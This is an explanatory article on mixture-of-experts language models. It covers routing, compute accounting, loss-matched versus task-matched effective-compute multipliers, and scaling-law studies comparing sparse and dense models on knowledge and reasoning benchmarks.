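# Mixture-of-experts models: when training loss improves more than reasoning

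## What is a mixture-of-experts model, and what does effective compute count?

A mixture-of-experts (MoE) model is a neural network that stores many parallel sub-networks and runs only a few of them on any one input. In an ordinary network, nearly every parameter (a number learned in training) takes part in every calculation, so a network with more parameters takes more computation to train and run. An MoE model can store more parameters without a proportional increase in computation. The idea dates from the early 1990s, and *Outrageously Large Neural Networks* (Shazeer, Mirhoseini and colleagues, 2017) brought it to large language models. It has since become standard. *Optimal Sparsity of Mixture-of-Experts Language Models for Reasoning Tasks* (Nakamura, Ishikawa and colleagues, 2025) lists Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3 among the flagship models that use it.

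Researchers and forecasters often express the benefit of a new design as a multiple of compute. The multiple is three if the older design would have needed three times as much compute for the same result. For MoE models, the multiple depends largely on which result they measure, because extra stored parameters seem to help some abilities more than others.

### From the dense layer to the expert layer

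A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict missing or upcoming ones. In a transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, each token is a vector of d numbers that passes through a stack of layers. A layer has two main parts. Attention moves information between tokens, and a feed-forward network then works on each token separately. Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer (2021), in *Switch Transformers*, write the feed-forward part as two matrix multiplications with a simple non-linear step between them:

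y = ReLU(x W₁) W₂

The feed-forward network's first matrix maps the token's vector x, of length d, to a vector several times longer. ReLU sets the negative entries to zero, and the second matrix maps the result back to length d. If the longer vector has length 4d, the two matrices have 8d² parameters, while the main attention matrices have about 4d², so the feed-forward network has roughly two thirds of the layer's parameters. A transformer that uses all of these parameters for every token is called a dense model.

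An MoE layer replaces the single feed-forward network with n of them, usually identical in shape but each with its own parameters. These are the experts. In the formulation that Nakamura and colleagues use, the layer handles each token in four steps:

1. A small matrix, the router, multiplies the token's vector and produces one score per expert, s₁ to sₙ.
2. The layer keeps the k highest scores and drops the others. This is top-k routing.
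3. It converts the k remaining scores into positive weights that add up to one: gᵢ = exp(sᵢ) / Σ exp(sⱼ), where the sum runs over the chosen experts only.
4. The chosen experts process the token, and the layer adds up their outputs in proportion to the weights: y = Σ gᵢ FFNᵢ(x).

If four experts have scores of 2, 1, 0 and −1 and k is 2, the first two get weights of about 0.73 and 0.27, and the layer does not run the other two on this token. The next token may go to a different pair, and the next MoE layer has its own router and experts.

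Ordinary training shapes the router and the experts together. Nobody assigns an expert to chemistry or French, and any specialisation is a by-product of training. Shazeer and colleagues found that their experts specialised by syntax and semantics. They also found that, without a correction, the router tends to keep choosing the same few experts, because those experts receive more training and are then chosen even more often. To prevent this, designers commonly add a load-balancing term to the training objective, a penalty that grows as tokens are distributed less evenly among the experts.

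Details vary between models. Fedus and colleagues compute the weights over all the experts before discarding any, and they send each token to a single expert. In the example above, this weighting gives 0.64 and 0.24, which no longer add up to one. *RouterInterp* (2026) still presents weighting before selection as the standard layer. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) describes a design in the line of DeepSeek-V3, which scores each expert independently with a sigmoid function and adds one shared expert that processes every token. This design balances the load by raising or lowering a bias for each expert, which affects which experts the layer selects but not how much each one contributes. Of these details, only the shared expert changes the compute count, because it is always in use.

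### Counting parameters and computation

An MoE model's total parameters are all the parameters it stores. Its active parameters are the ones that process a given token, which include the chosen experts and the parts every token passes through, such as attention. For example, a model with 64 experts per layer, of which each token uses 8, might have 7 billion total parameters and 1 billion active ones. It would need the memory of a 7-billion-parameter model but do about as much arithmetic per token as a 1-billion-parameter one.

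Sparsity is the share of experts not used for a given token, here 1 − 8/64, or 87.5%. The share of unused parameters is close, at 85.7% (6 billion out of 7 billion). In *Parameters vs FLOPs*, Abnar, Shah and colleagues (2025) caution that sparsity alone doesn't give the number of active parameters, because attention and some other parts of the network are never sparse.

The two sizes can differ greatly. In *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021) compared an MoE model with 1.1 trillion total parameters to a dense model with 6.7 billion. The MoE model had more than 160 times as many parameters but took only about 30% more computation to train.

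Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations spent on training, measured in FLOPs (floating-point operations). The usual estimate is

training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens.

The six counts the operations per parameter for each token. Making the prediction takes one multiplication and one addition, and working backwards through the network to calculate how the parameter should change takes about four more operations. In a dense model, active and total parameters are the same, so the formula is the familiar 6ND. Abnar and colleagues compared the active-parameter version with a more detailed count that covers attention, experts and the output layer separately. The ratio of the two stayed close to one at every sparsity they tried, and the remaining gap shrank as models grew.

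Their simplified count leaves out the router, which is safe at ordinary sizes. In the larger setting in *Load Balancing Mixture of Experts with Similarity Preserving Routers* (2025), the routers make up 0.018% of all parameters. In a layer of width 2,048 that uses 8 of 64 full-sized experts, routing adds less than 0.1% to the experts' compute, given the compute per router parameter that Abnar and colleagues assume.

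Training the imagined model on 100 billion tokens takes 6 × 10⁹ × 10¹¹, or 6 × 10²⁰, FLOPs. Training a dense model with 7 billion parameters on the same tokens takes 4.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs, seven times as much. The MoE model sees about 14 tokens per total parameter, which is the convention here, or 100 per active parameter. Authors use both ratios, and the difference matters when judging whether a model has had enough data to make use of its size.

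Mixture-of-experts models also need memory and communication between chips, which FLOPs don't measure. All 7 billion parameters have to be held in memory, and when the experts are spread over many chips, tokens have to be sent to them and back. Abnar and colleagues acknowledge that they count neither memory nor communication, and that the burden of both could rise with sparsity. A saving in FLOPs is therefore an upper estimate of the saving in money or time, unless the hardware suits the model unusually well.

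### Loss, perplexity and task scores

The standard measure of how well a language model has learned is its pretraining loss. The model assigns a probability to each token that occurs in a body of general text, and the loss is the average negative logarithm of these probabilities. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of 1.39. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, so lower is better for both. A loss of 2 corresponds to a perplexity of about 7.4, which means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing between about seven equally likely tokens.

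Pretraining loss is an average over every token in the text, whether the token belongs to the name of a river, the second half of a stock phrase or the last line of a calculation. Each kind of token counts in proportion to how often it occurs. So two models can in principle have the same loss and be good at different things.

Researchers test individual abilities with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. They can report accuracy, the share of questions the model gets right, or task loss, the same prediction error measured only on the correct answers. Nakamura and colleagues compute task loss by placing the correct answer after the question and averaging the error over only the answer's tokens. Task loss changes smoothly where accuracy can jump, so it is easier to track in small models that rarely get a hard question completely right.

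### What effective compute measures

Suppose a dense model needs 20 units of training compute to reach a certain score and an MoE model reaches the same score with 5. The MoE model's effective compute is then 20, the amount the dense reference model needs, and its compute multiplier is 20/5, or 4. Artetxe and colleagues use these numbers to explain what they call a speedup factor. In practice, no dense model matches the MoE model's score exactly, so they interpolate between the nearest dense models they trained.

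*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) more formally defines the gain of a new training method over an old one as a function f(C), such that the new method, given compute C/f(C), matches the performance of the old method given C. The multiplier is the value of f at one chosen amount of compute. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expresses the multiplier in terms of money in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. With a multiplier of two, a developer gets a model that solves 40% of some set of coding tasks for $5 million instead of $10 million.

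All three definitions leave open how to measure "performance" or "score". Amodei uses a share of coding tasks. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) use pretraining loss in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They start from a formula in which loss falls as parameters and data grow, and treat a better method as if it had enlarged the model or the dataset. From results for about 230 models on Wikipedia and newspaper text, they estimate that the compute needed for a given level of performance halved roughly every eight months between 2012 and 2023. This estimate is about predicting such text, and their data don't show whether the compute needed for a given level of mathematical skill fell at the same pace.

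For dense models built with the same recipe, it mostly doesn't matter which measure of performance is used to calculate effective compute. More compute lowers the loss and raises scores on fact questions and mathematics, each along its own curve, so a model's position on one curve gives its position on the others. This may not hold for an MoE model. It stores as much as a large dense model but uses only as much compute per token as a small one, so there may be no single dense model that matches it on every measure.

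Suppose, using invented figures, that the model from the earlier example, trained with 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, matches the loss of a dense model trained with 1.8 × 10²¹, the fact-recall score of one trained with 3 × 10²¹ and the mathematics score of one trained with 1.2 × 10²¹. Its multiplier is 3 on loss, 5 on recall and 2 on mathematics. All three numbers are correct, but saying only that "this model has three times the effective compute" would understate its recall and overstate its mathematics. A multiplier should therefore be reported with the measure used to match the models. It is loss-matched if the two models have equal pretraining loss, and task-matched if they have equal scores on a named task.

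An effective-compute figure also needs a stated scale. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage over the LSTM, the older architecture it replaced, was 7.9-fold at one level of loss and 29-fold at a lower one. They did no such experiment for MoE models, which they judged hard to evaluate cleanly in their set-up, and instead took a single factor of two from the literature.

People who rely on effective compute know about these weaknesses. Amodei calls the numbers "a crude average". *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses effective compute as one of its central quantities. It acknowledges that this reduces algorithmic progress to a single dimension, but keeps the measure as a useful enough abstraction. That is reasonable if the multipliers for different abilities are similar. If they differ by a large factor, a forecast that uses a loss-matched multiplier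 to predict, say, automated research could be off by that factor.

### Four ways to match an MoE model with a dense one

How well an MoE model compares with a dense one depends heavily on what the experimenter holds equal. The table uses the MoE model with 1 billion active and 7 billion total parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens.

| Held equal | Dense counterpart | What the comparison can show |
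|---|---|---|
| Active parameters | 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs) | What extra stored parameters add when each token costs the same |
| Total parameters | 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens (4.2 × 10²¹ FLOPs) | Whether stored parameters can stand in for parameters that every token uses |
| Training compute | Any with the same product, e.g. 2 billion parameters on 50 billion tokens | Which design makes better use of a fixed budget |
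| Pretraining loss | Whichever dense model reaches the same loss | Whether loss predicts task scores regardless of design |

Matching two models on active parameters also matches them on training compute, as long as both see the same number of tokens. The two comparisons differ once the experimenter can trade model size against data. A dense model with 2 billion parameters trained on 50 billion tokens also takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, and it may well be better than the one with 1 billion. A 7-billion-parameter model fits the budget too, but only with about 14 billion tokens, or two per parameter, which would leave it badly undertrained. A fair test of equal compute therefore compares the best dense model for the budget with the best MoE model for it. Abnar and colleagues come close to this by varying both model size and sparsity, from fully dense to 98% sparse, at each of several budgets.

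Readers most easily misjudge comparisons at equal total size. *Mixture of Parrots* (Jelassi, Mohri and colleagues, 2024) compares MoE and dense models both at equal active parameters and at equal total parameters. When total parameters are equal, the dense model has had far more compute, seven times as much in the example. If it then beats the MoE model at mathematics, the extra 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOPs may be the entire reason, so the result does not show that the MoE model wastes compute. A draw is strong evidence in favour of experts, since the MoE model used a seventh of the compute. Comparing at equal total size is also right for someone limited by memory, such as a user who wants the best model that fits on a given machine.

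Abnar and colleagues and Nakamura and colleagues both ask the narrower question of whether sparser models do worse on particular tasks than denser models with the same pretraining loss. If they do, loss is an incomplete summary of what a model can do. This would not show that sparse models are a poor use of compute. In the invented figures above, the MoE model is worse at mathematics than the dense model with the same loss, which took three times as much compute to train, but better than a dense model trained with the same compute as the MoE model. Whether the MoE model reasons worse or better than a dense model therefore depends on whether the two are matched on loss or on training compute.

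The task labels can also cause confusion. Researchers call a benchmark a knowledge task if it mainly tests recall of facts, and a reasoning task if it mainly tests several steps of work on the material in the question. TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, is a knowledge task, and GSM8K, a set of school-level arithmetic word problems, is a reasoning task. Papers differ on how to classify HellaSwag, in which the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short passage. Nakamura and colleagues group it with memorisation, Jelassi and colleagues treat it as commonsense reasoning, and Abnar and colleagues put it under language understanding. It helps to check which benchmarks two papers count as reasoning before concluding that they disagree about it.

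In most published comparisons at equal compute, mixture-of-experts models have an effective-compute multiplier above one when measured by pretraining loss. Researchers disagree about whether this multiplier also holds for knowledge and reasoning, or is too low for knowledge and too high for reasoning.

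## How much training compute do experts save when loss is the yardstick?

To estimate the saving, researchers train many fairly small models and fit a formula, called a scaling law, to their losses. They then read off how much compute a dense model and an MoE model each need to reach the same loss. For dense models the usual form is

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + e,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and e is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and data. The other letters are fitted constants. An MoE model needs at least one more variable, because its total and active parameters differ. Published savings range from about threefold to more than fortyfold, and an influential early study predicted that in very large models the saving would vanish.

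### An early law with shrinking gains

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, fitted their law to 168 models of six sizes, with 2 to 512 experts and three different methods of choosing an expert for each token. Every model saw the same 130 billion tokens. Leaving out a correction for very small and very large numbers of experts, their formula is

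log L = a log N + b log E + c (log N)(log E) + d,

where N is the number of active parameters and E the number of experts. For the best of the three methods, a is −0.082, b is −0.108 and c is 0.009. If c were zero, doubling the experts would cut the loss by the same percentage in a model of any size. Because c is positive, the benefit shrinks as models grow. Doubling the experts cuts the loss by about 3% in a model with 10 million active parameters, but by less than 2% in one with a billion.

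Clark and colleagues also used the law to find the dense model with the same loss as a given MoE model. An MoE model with 5 million active parameters and 128 experts matches a dense model of about 55 million. By their published coefficients, a model with 128 experts matches a dense model about 3.6 times its active size at 1.3 billion active parameters, and about 1.5 times at 100 billion. All the models trained on the same number of tokens, so these size ratios are also compute ratios. The ratio falls to one at 937 billion active parameters for the best method and at about 85 billion for the other two, and experts would not lower the loss of larger models.

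The weak point is the fixed number of training tokens, 130 billion. That is 100 tokens per active parameter for a model with 1.3 billion active parameters, which is plenty. For a model with 937 billion, it is only 0.14 per active parameter, and nobody would train a model that large on so little text. Clark and colleagues warned that their cut-offs depended heavily on the number of tokens and expected them to rise with longer training.

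### Longer training and smaller experts

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, set out to show that the shrinking gains came from two choices in the earlier work, the fixed training length and the fixed size of each expert. They trained over 100 models on 16 to 130 billion tokens and varied the granularity G, which is how many times smaller an expert is than the ordinary feed-forward network. At a granularity of 8, each expert is an eighth of the usual size and each token goes to eight times as many of them. The number of active parameters stays the same, but the router has far more combinations to choose from. Their law is

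L = c + (g/G^γ + a)/N^α + b/D^β,

where N now stands for total parameters. Smaller experts lower the loss, with diminishing returns. Very small ones can backfire, because the router has to score every expert for every token, and at some point that work costs more than the finer choice is worth.

The data term accounts for the disagreement with the earlier study. Its exponent β is 0.147 for MoE models and 0.127 for dense ones, but its coefficient b is also larger for MoE models. An MoE model therefore does worse when tokens are scarce but gains more from additional ones. If models keep growing while the amount of training text stays fixed, they become so undertrained that the dense design does better. When Krajewski and colleagues chose the best size, training length and granularity for each compute budget, the advantage of experts grew with scale. They estimate that an MoE model trained with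 10²⁰ FLOPs matches a dense model trained with 20 times as much compute, and that this factor exceeds 40 above 10²⁵ FLOPs.

Later experiments with very small models support the point about training length. In *Slicing and Dicing* (2026), MoE models with 10 million active parameters did worse than dense ones after 200 million tokens but better after 4 billion. The lower figure is 20 tokens per active parameter, a common rule of thumb for the best use of compute. At 20 million active parameters, the MoE models overtook the dense ones somewhere between 400 million and 2 billion tokens.

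The multiples of 20 and 40 are less certain than the trend. The largest models in the study had 3.7 billion total parameters, or about 86 million active ones by the study's own formulas. Even the longest run at that size would have used less than 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the twentyfold figure is at the edge of the data and the fortyfold figure is five orders of magnitude beyond it. Compute multiples are also very sensitive to the dense baseline, because loss falls so slowly as compute grows. On the dense curve that Krajewski and colleagues fitted, a dense model whose loss is 0.1 too high at around 2.5, perhaps because of a badly chosen learning rate, would seem to need more than twice the compute.

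### Sparsity at a fixed budget

Abnar and colleagues, at Apple, studied how best to use a fixed amount of training compute. They trained models on parts of RedPajama, an open collection of 1.2 trillion tokens of web pages, code and encyclopaedia text. They used five compute budgets from 3 × 10¹⁹ to 10²¹ FLOPs and seven levels of sparsity from 0 to 98%, and tuned the learning rate and several other settings.

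For each budget they fitted a surface that gives the loss for any combination of total size and sparsity. At any one level of sparsity, the plot of loss against total size is a U-shaped curve. Models on the left side are too small to make good use of the text, and models on the right side are so large that the budget allows too few tokens. The bottom of the U is the best size for that budget and sparsity.

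As sparsity rose, the minimum of the U-shaped loss curve fell steadily. With no limit on total size, the sparsest models had the lowest loss at every compute budget. The best sparse models had more total parameters than the best dense ones but fewer active parameters, which left compute to train on more tokens. Abnar and colleagues saw no significant difference between budgets in how steeply loss fell with sparsity, so the gains changed little with scale within this range.

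A limit on total size changes the answer. Making a model of fixed size sparser means using fewer of its parameters on each token. The compute saved pays for more tokens, but at some point they no longer make up for the thinner processing of each one, so there is a best level of sparsity. It rises with total size. For models of up to about 500 million parameters, the best level was zero at most budgets, meaning a plain dense model. For large models it approached 100%, because a dense model of the same size could afford very little text. At a given size, a larger budget favoured less sparsity. (The paper's discussion section has this last trend the other way round, but its main results and its appendix agree on a decrease.)

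An MoE model can therefore beat a dense model with the same total parameters and training compute, provided both are large for their compute budget. *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource* (2025) reports this result for a carefully designed MoE model. The MoE model still has one advantage in this comparison, because it uses less compute per token and so can train on more tokens with the same total compute.

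### The loss formula with sparsity

Abnar and colleagues also fitted a single formula across budgets, in which N is total parameters and S is sparsity:

L = a/N^α + b/D^β + c/(1 − S)^λ + d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) + e

The first two terms and the last are those of the dense law. The two in between need more explanation.

- **c/(1 − S)^λ** depends on sparsity alone. The fitted λ is negative (−0.167), so the term amounts to 0.46 × (1 − S)^0.167 and falls as the model becomes sparser. It captures the benefit of having more experts to choose from.
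- **d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ)** is the cost of using few parameters on each token. Since 1 − S is the share of experts in use, (1 − S)N is roughly the number of active parameters. The exponents δ and γ both come out at about 0.16, so the term behaves almost exactly like a power of that number.

The table applies the published coefficients to the previous section's example, an MoE model with 7 billion total and 1 billion active parameters that uses 8 of 64 experts, and to the two dense models of matching size. All three train on 100 billion tokens.

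| Term | Dense, 1 billion | MoE, 7 billion total, 1 billion active | Dense, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total parameters, a/N^α | 0.072 | 0.022 | 0.022 |
| Training tokens, b/D^β | 0.244 | 0.244 | 0.244 |
| Sparsity alone, c/(1 − S)^λ | 0.460 | 0.325 | 0.460 |
| Parameters per token, d/((1 − S)^δ N^γ) | 0.633 | 0.648 | 0.464 |
| Floor, e | 0.940 | 0.940 | 0.940 |
| Predicted loss | 2.35 | 2.18 | 2.13 |

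The MoE model's loss is much closer to the large dense model's than to the small one's, though it takes as much compute to train as the small one. Its lead over the small dense model comes almost entirely from the first and third terms, which reflect what it stores. It falls behind the large dense model because of the fourth term, which reflects how much it computes.

The formula also gives a compute multiplier. The dense model that reaches a loss of 2.18 with the least training compute would have about 4.5 billion parameters and take about 2.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs to train. The MoE model takes 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, so its loss-matched multiplier is about four.

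The formula is reliable only near the data behind it. Abnar and colleagues held out the 98% sparse models as a test. The formula explained 99% of the variation in the losses it was fitted to, but only 68% in the held-out ones. It also makes the odd prediction that, above about 50 billion total parameters, a model with 87.5% sparsity would reach a lower loss than a dense model of the same total size trained on the same tokens, with a fraction of the compute. Krajewski and colleagues considered that kind of result unlikely and chose the form of their own law partly for that reason. The experiments could hardly have tested the prediction, since even the largest budget would train a 50-billion-parameter dense model on only about 3 billion tokens.

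### A direct test at very small scale

The ordering in the table, with the MoE model between the two dense ones, also appears in an experiment with no fitted law. In *Dense vs Sparse Pretraining at Tiny Scale*, Wael (2026) trained three small models on TinyStories, a collection of simple short stories. The MoE model had four experts per layer and used two for each token, which gave it 21.06 million total and 14.77 million active parameters. One dense model had 14.89 million parameters and the other had 21.06 million. All three models used the same text, optimiser and schedule, and Wael trained each with three random seeds.

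After 426 million tokens, the smaller dense model had an average loss of 1.6545, the MoE model 1.5788 and the larger dense model 1.5608. The MoE model's loss was 0.076 lower than that of the dense model with equal active size and 0.018 higher than that of the one with equal total size. Results varied by only about 0.002 between seeds, so chance does not explain either difference. The MoE model closed 81% of the gap between the smaller dense model and the larger one. The corresponding figure in the table above is 78%, but those models are hundreds of times larger and much sparser, so the similarity is probably a coincidence.

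During training, the MoE model's lead over the smaller dense model grew, and its deficit against the larger one narrowed sharply but did not close. This fits the finding that MoE models need longer training for their advantages to appear.

Some of the MoE model's lead over the equal-active dense model may come from how their parameters are divided rather than from routing. In models this small, the table that turns tokens into vectors takes up much of the parameter budget. Wael matched the models by adjusting their width, which left the MoE model with a smaller table (7.7 against 9.6 million parameters) and a larger feed-forward part in use for each token (6.3 against 4.3 million). Wael does not claim that the results extend to larger models or broader text.

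### Savings stated as a multiple

Tian, Chen and colleagues at Ant Group, which develops the Ling models, modelled the loss-matched compute multiplier directly in *Towards Greater Leverage* (2025). They call it "efficiency leverage".

The team set its baseline more carefully than most. Before comparing designs, it found the best learning rate, batch size and split between model size and data at each compute budget, separately for dense and MoE models. The best settings differed between the two. At large budgets, MoE models did better with bigger batches, since each expert learns from only part of every batch. The team then trained over 300 models, most of them to isolate the effect of a single design choice.

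Sparsity mattered most. With the compute per token held constant, they varied the pool of experts from 2 to 256, and the largest pool, of which each token used 0.8%, gave the lowest loss at every budget from 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²⁰ FLOPs. Expert size had a smaller effect, and here they disagree with Krajewski and colleagues. As experts shrank, the loss fell at first and then rose again, with the best granularity around 12 on a scale where an expert of the traditional size scores 0.5. Their combined law is

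leverage = Â^(α + β log G + γ (log G)²), with α = a + d log C.

Here C is the training compute and Â is the share of experts in use, adjusted slightly upward so that the savings level off in extremely sparse models. Â is below one for any sparse model and the exponent is negative, so the leverage is above one. The fitted d is also negative, so as C grows, the exponent becomes more negative and the leverage increases.

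Tian and colleagues report a leverage of more than 7 for a model that uses 3.1% of its experts, with a granularity of 12 and a budget of 10²² FLOPs. Their printed coefficients give 7.2 if the logarithm of compute (C) is to base 10 and that of granularity (G) is to base 2. Those bases also reproduce their best granularity. The same design has a leverage of about 4.6 at 10²⁰ FLOPs. It would have a leverage of between 14 and 15 at 10²⁵ FLOPs, but that budget is far outside their data.

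The team tested the prediction with a larger pair of models. Ling-mini-beta has 17.5 billion total parameters and 0.85 billion active ones, and the dense model has 6.1 billion. Both trained on the same trillion tokens. The MoE model finished with a slightly lower training loss and did slightly better on a set of benchmarks, with about a seventh of the compute. This is the strongest single piece of evidence for a large saving, because the team made the prediction first and tested it at a compute budget well above those of the earlier runs. However, the team did not search for the best dense model. At 164 tokens per parameter, the dense model had trained far beyond the point where more text is the best use of compute. A larger dense model trained on less text might have reached the same loss with less compute, so the true multiplier could be somewhat below seven.

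For the earlier example with 8 of 64 experts, at 6 × 10²⁰ FLOPs, the law of Tian and colleagues gives a multiplier between two and three, depending on expert size, and the formula of Abnar and colleagues gives about four. These agree reasonably well, given that the teams and data were different. The twentyfold saving at 10²⁰ FLOPs is harder to reconcile with the other estimates. That figure is for a model in which each token uses one sixty-fourth of the expert parameters, and for a model that sparse the law of Tian and colleagues gives between five and six. Their dense baselines were tuned more carefully, which is a good reason to prefer the lower figure.

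The laws also differ on how the saving changes with scale. It shrank when every model saw the same number of tokens. When training length varied, it held steady in one study and grew in two. The studies give little reason to expect the saving to disappear in large models. How fast it grows is much less certain, because a small error in a fitted exponent becomes a large error in the predicted saving over several orders of magnitude.

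### What FLOPs leave out

A count of FLOPs leaves out the text that a developer has to find for training, as well as memory and communication between chips. Experts save little or no text. In the worked example, the dense model that matches the MoE model's loss trains on about 90 billion tokens, against the MoE model's 100 billion. The fits by Tian and colleagues agree. For a design that uses about 8% of its experts, the best MoE model at 10²² FLOPs trains on about 320 billion tokens, while the best dense model trains on 180 billion. The dense design needs about 3.6 times the compute to reach the MoE model's loss, and with that much compute it also does best with about 320 billion tokens. The whole saving comes from doing less arithmetic on each token. Experts can still help a developer who has run out of good text, since a sparse model reaches a lower loss than a dense one with the same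 active parameters on the same tokens.

The extra memory can be large. Ling-mini-beta does a seventh of the dense model's arithmetic but stores almost three times as many parameters. Communication also adds time, because chips sit idle until tokens arrive from other chips.

Sarkar, Tang and Zha (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Is Not Cluster-Optimal*, include these costs in the choice of model. Developers usually pick a design with a scaling law and adapt it to the hardware afterwards. Sarkar and colleagues, who work at Amazon, cite the report on Kimi K2, a large Chinese MoE model, as an example of this practice. They propose replacing the fixed compute budget with the compute that a given cluster can deliver for a given design:

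deliverable compute = peak compute × utilisation × share of time spent training

Peak compute is what the chips could do in the available time if they never paused. Utilisation is the fraction of this that goes into arithmetic the model actually requires, and it depends on the design. Suppose that an MoE model needs a seventh of a dense model's FLOPs but runs at 20% utilisation where the dense model runs at 40%. It then saves a factor of 3.5 in chip time, half of what the FLOPs suggest. (The percentages are invented, but Sarkar and colleagues note that training speed can differ several-fold between designs with the same predicted loss.)

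They fitted a new scaling law to MoE models with up to 2.7 billion active and 79 billion total parameters. When they counted only FLOPs, they found, as the Apple and Ant Group teams had, that loss kept falling as sparsity increased, up to the highest sparsity in their data, where each token leaves 98.5% of the parameters unused. A FLOP budget alone therefore can't determine when to stop adding experts.

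Sarkar and colleagues then calculated what four servers with Nvidia B200 chips could train in five days. Beyond 96% sparsity, the servers could no longer deliver the FLOPs that the plan required. The best design for this hardware was less sparse than the best design by FLOP count, and its predicted loss was 0.031 lower than that of the sparsest design on the same machines. In training runs with up to 250 billion total parameters, the ranking of designs by loss changed when they compared them at equal hardware time instead of equal FLOPs, as their method had predicted. The best level of sparsity therefore depends partly on the cluster, and faster links between chips or more memory would raise it.

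## What improves when experts are added and compute per token stays the same?

Adding experts lowers the average loss, but the average doesn't show which abilities improve. To test this, Jelassi and colleagues added experts to small models while keeping compute per token fixed, then measured both recall and performance on problems that take several steps. They started with two artificial tasks and moved on to ordinary text and mathematics. In their experiments, recall improved with the total number of parameters a model stores, while scores on graph problems, commonsense questions and mathematics depended much more on how many parameters it uses for each token.

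### A phone book and a shortest path

The phone-book task tests only memory. Each entry pairs a random five-letter name with a random eight-digit number, and no rule connects the two, so the model has to store every number separately. A model trains on a list of entries, then receives a name from the list and has to produce all eight digits correctly. Jelassi and colleagues used seven lists of 100,000 to 3 million entries and defined a model's capacity as the longest list on which it answered at least 90% of 1,000 sampled queries correctly. Eight random digits carry about 26.6 bits of information, so the numbers in the longest list carry about 80 million bits, or 10 megabytes.

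The models had 12 layers. The dense ones had a width (the length d of each token's vector) of 256, 512 or 1,024. The MoE ones had a width of 256 or 512 and 8 to 64 experts per layer, and each token used two experts per layer.

An MoE model memorised about as many entries as a dense model with the same total number of parameters, even when each token went to only 2 of 64 experts. In the most striking case, an MoE model with 42 million active parameters outperformed a dense model with ten times as many parameters. This result is hard to reconcile with the model sizes listed for the experiment. The feed-forward networks were only as wide as the token's vector, where four times as wide is usual, so a dense model with 12 layers and a width of 1,024 has fewer than 100 million parameters. The dense model in the comparison must have been larger than any on the list. The general pattern doesn't depend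 on this comparison.

The models made at most 15 passes through the phone book, so the measured capacity may reflect how fast a model memorises as well as how much it can hold. In *MoRE*, Wong, Goel and Boix-Adserà (2026) repeated the task with up to 1,500 passes to get closer to the models' capacity limit. They compared ordinary MoE models with versions that had many more experts but did the same amount of arithmetic per token. The versions with more experts memorised more entries at every size tried, so the benefit of stored parameters doesn't come from stopping training early.

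In the shortest-path task, by contrast, memory is of little use. The model reads a list of all the connections in a graph of 50 points, followed by two of the points, and has to write out a shortest path between them. Everything it needs is in the input, and it has to work out the answer by following connections. Jelassi and colleagues generated the graphs at random, connecting each pair of points with a fixed probability. They trained on a million graphs and tested on 1,000 new ones.

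On this task, wider dense models were much more accurate. Adding experts at a fixed width gave only limited and inconsistent improvement, so an MoE model did worse than a dense model with the same total parameters. Active parameters predicted accuracy better than total parameters did.

In this experiment, only the width could change the number of active parameters, because depth was fixed and every token used two experts. A wider model computes more per token, but it also has longer vectors for holding intermediate results and larger attention matrices. Adding experts changes none of these. The experiment therefore shows that something about width matters for finding paths, but it doesn't establish whether that is the amount of arithmetic, the length of the vectors or the attention. Jelassi and colleagues favour the length of the vectors, and prove that one-layer models need a minimum width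 to solve a related graph problem, however many experts they have. To separate the possibilities, an experimenter would have to vary the number of experts per token, or the depth, while keeping the width fixed.

Training length may also have affected the results. MoE models generally need more data than dense ones to show an advantage, and in a layer with 64 experts and two in use, each expert processes only one token in 32 on average. All the models were trained on the same million graphs. Too little training data per expert could partly explain why adding experts didn't improve results on the graph task, though the same models didn't show this problem on the phone-book task.

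### Models trained on text and mathematics

Real benchmarks rarely separate memory from computation so neatly. To test whether the pattern holds on them, Jelassi and colleagues trained two collections of language models from scratch, one on general text and one on mathematics, with about 65 billion tokens each. All the models had 20 layers. The dense models had widths of 256 to 4,096 and between 16 million and 2.1 billion parameters. The MoE models had widths of 256, 512 and 1,024, with 18, 58 and 200 million active parameters respectively. At each width, they trained versions with 8, 16, 32 and 64 experts per layer, and each token again used two experts.

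The smallest width also included a model with 256 experts. It has roughly as many total parameters as the dense model with a width of 2,048, which has 569 million, but still only 18 million active ones. At each MoE width, adding experts therefore increases total parameters many times over while hardly changing the compute per token.

The tests fall into three groups, covering knowledge, common sense and mathematics. A typical knowledge question asks which Lloyd Webber musical had its US premiere on 10 December 1993. A commonsense question asks where someone might go to be around people, and offers a race track, populated areas, a desert and an apartment as answers. A mathematics question gives the remainder when n is divided by 7 and asks for the remainder of a product of three expressions in n.

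| Group | Benchmarks | Approximate range of average scores | Better predictor of the score |
|---|---|---|---|
| World knowledge | TriviaQA, Natural Questions, HotpotQA, WebQuestions, ComplexWebQuestions | 6–35% | Total parameters |
| Commonsense | ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, CommonsenseQA, HellaSwag, OpenbookQA, PIQA, SciQ, SIQA, WinoGrande | 39–53% | Active parameters |
| Mathematics | SVAMP, GSM8K, GSM-Hard, Hendrycks-MATH, Minerva-MATH | 2–44% | Active parameters |

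The knowledge scores are F1 scores, which give partial credit when an answer shares some words with the correct one. The others are accuracies.

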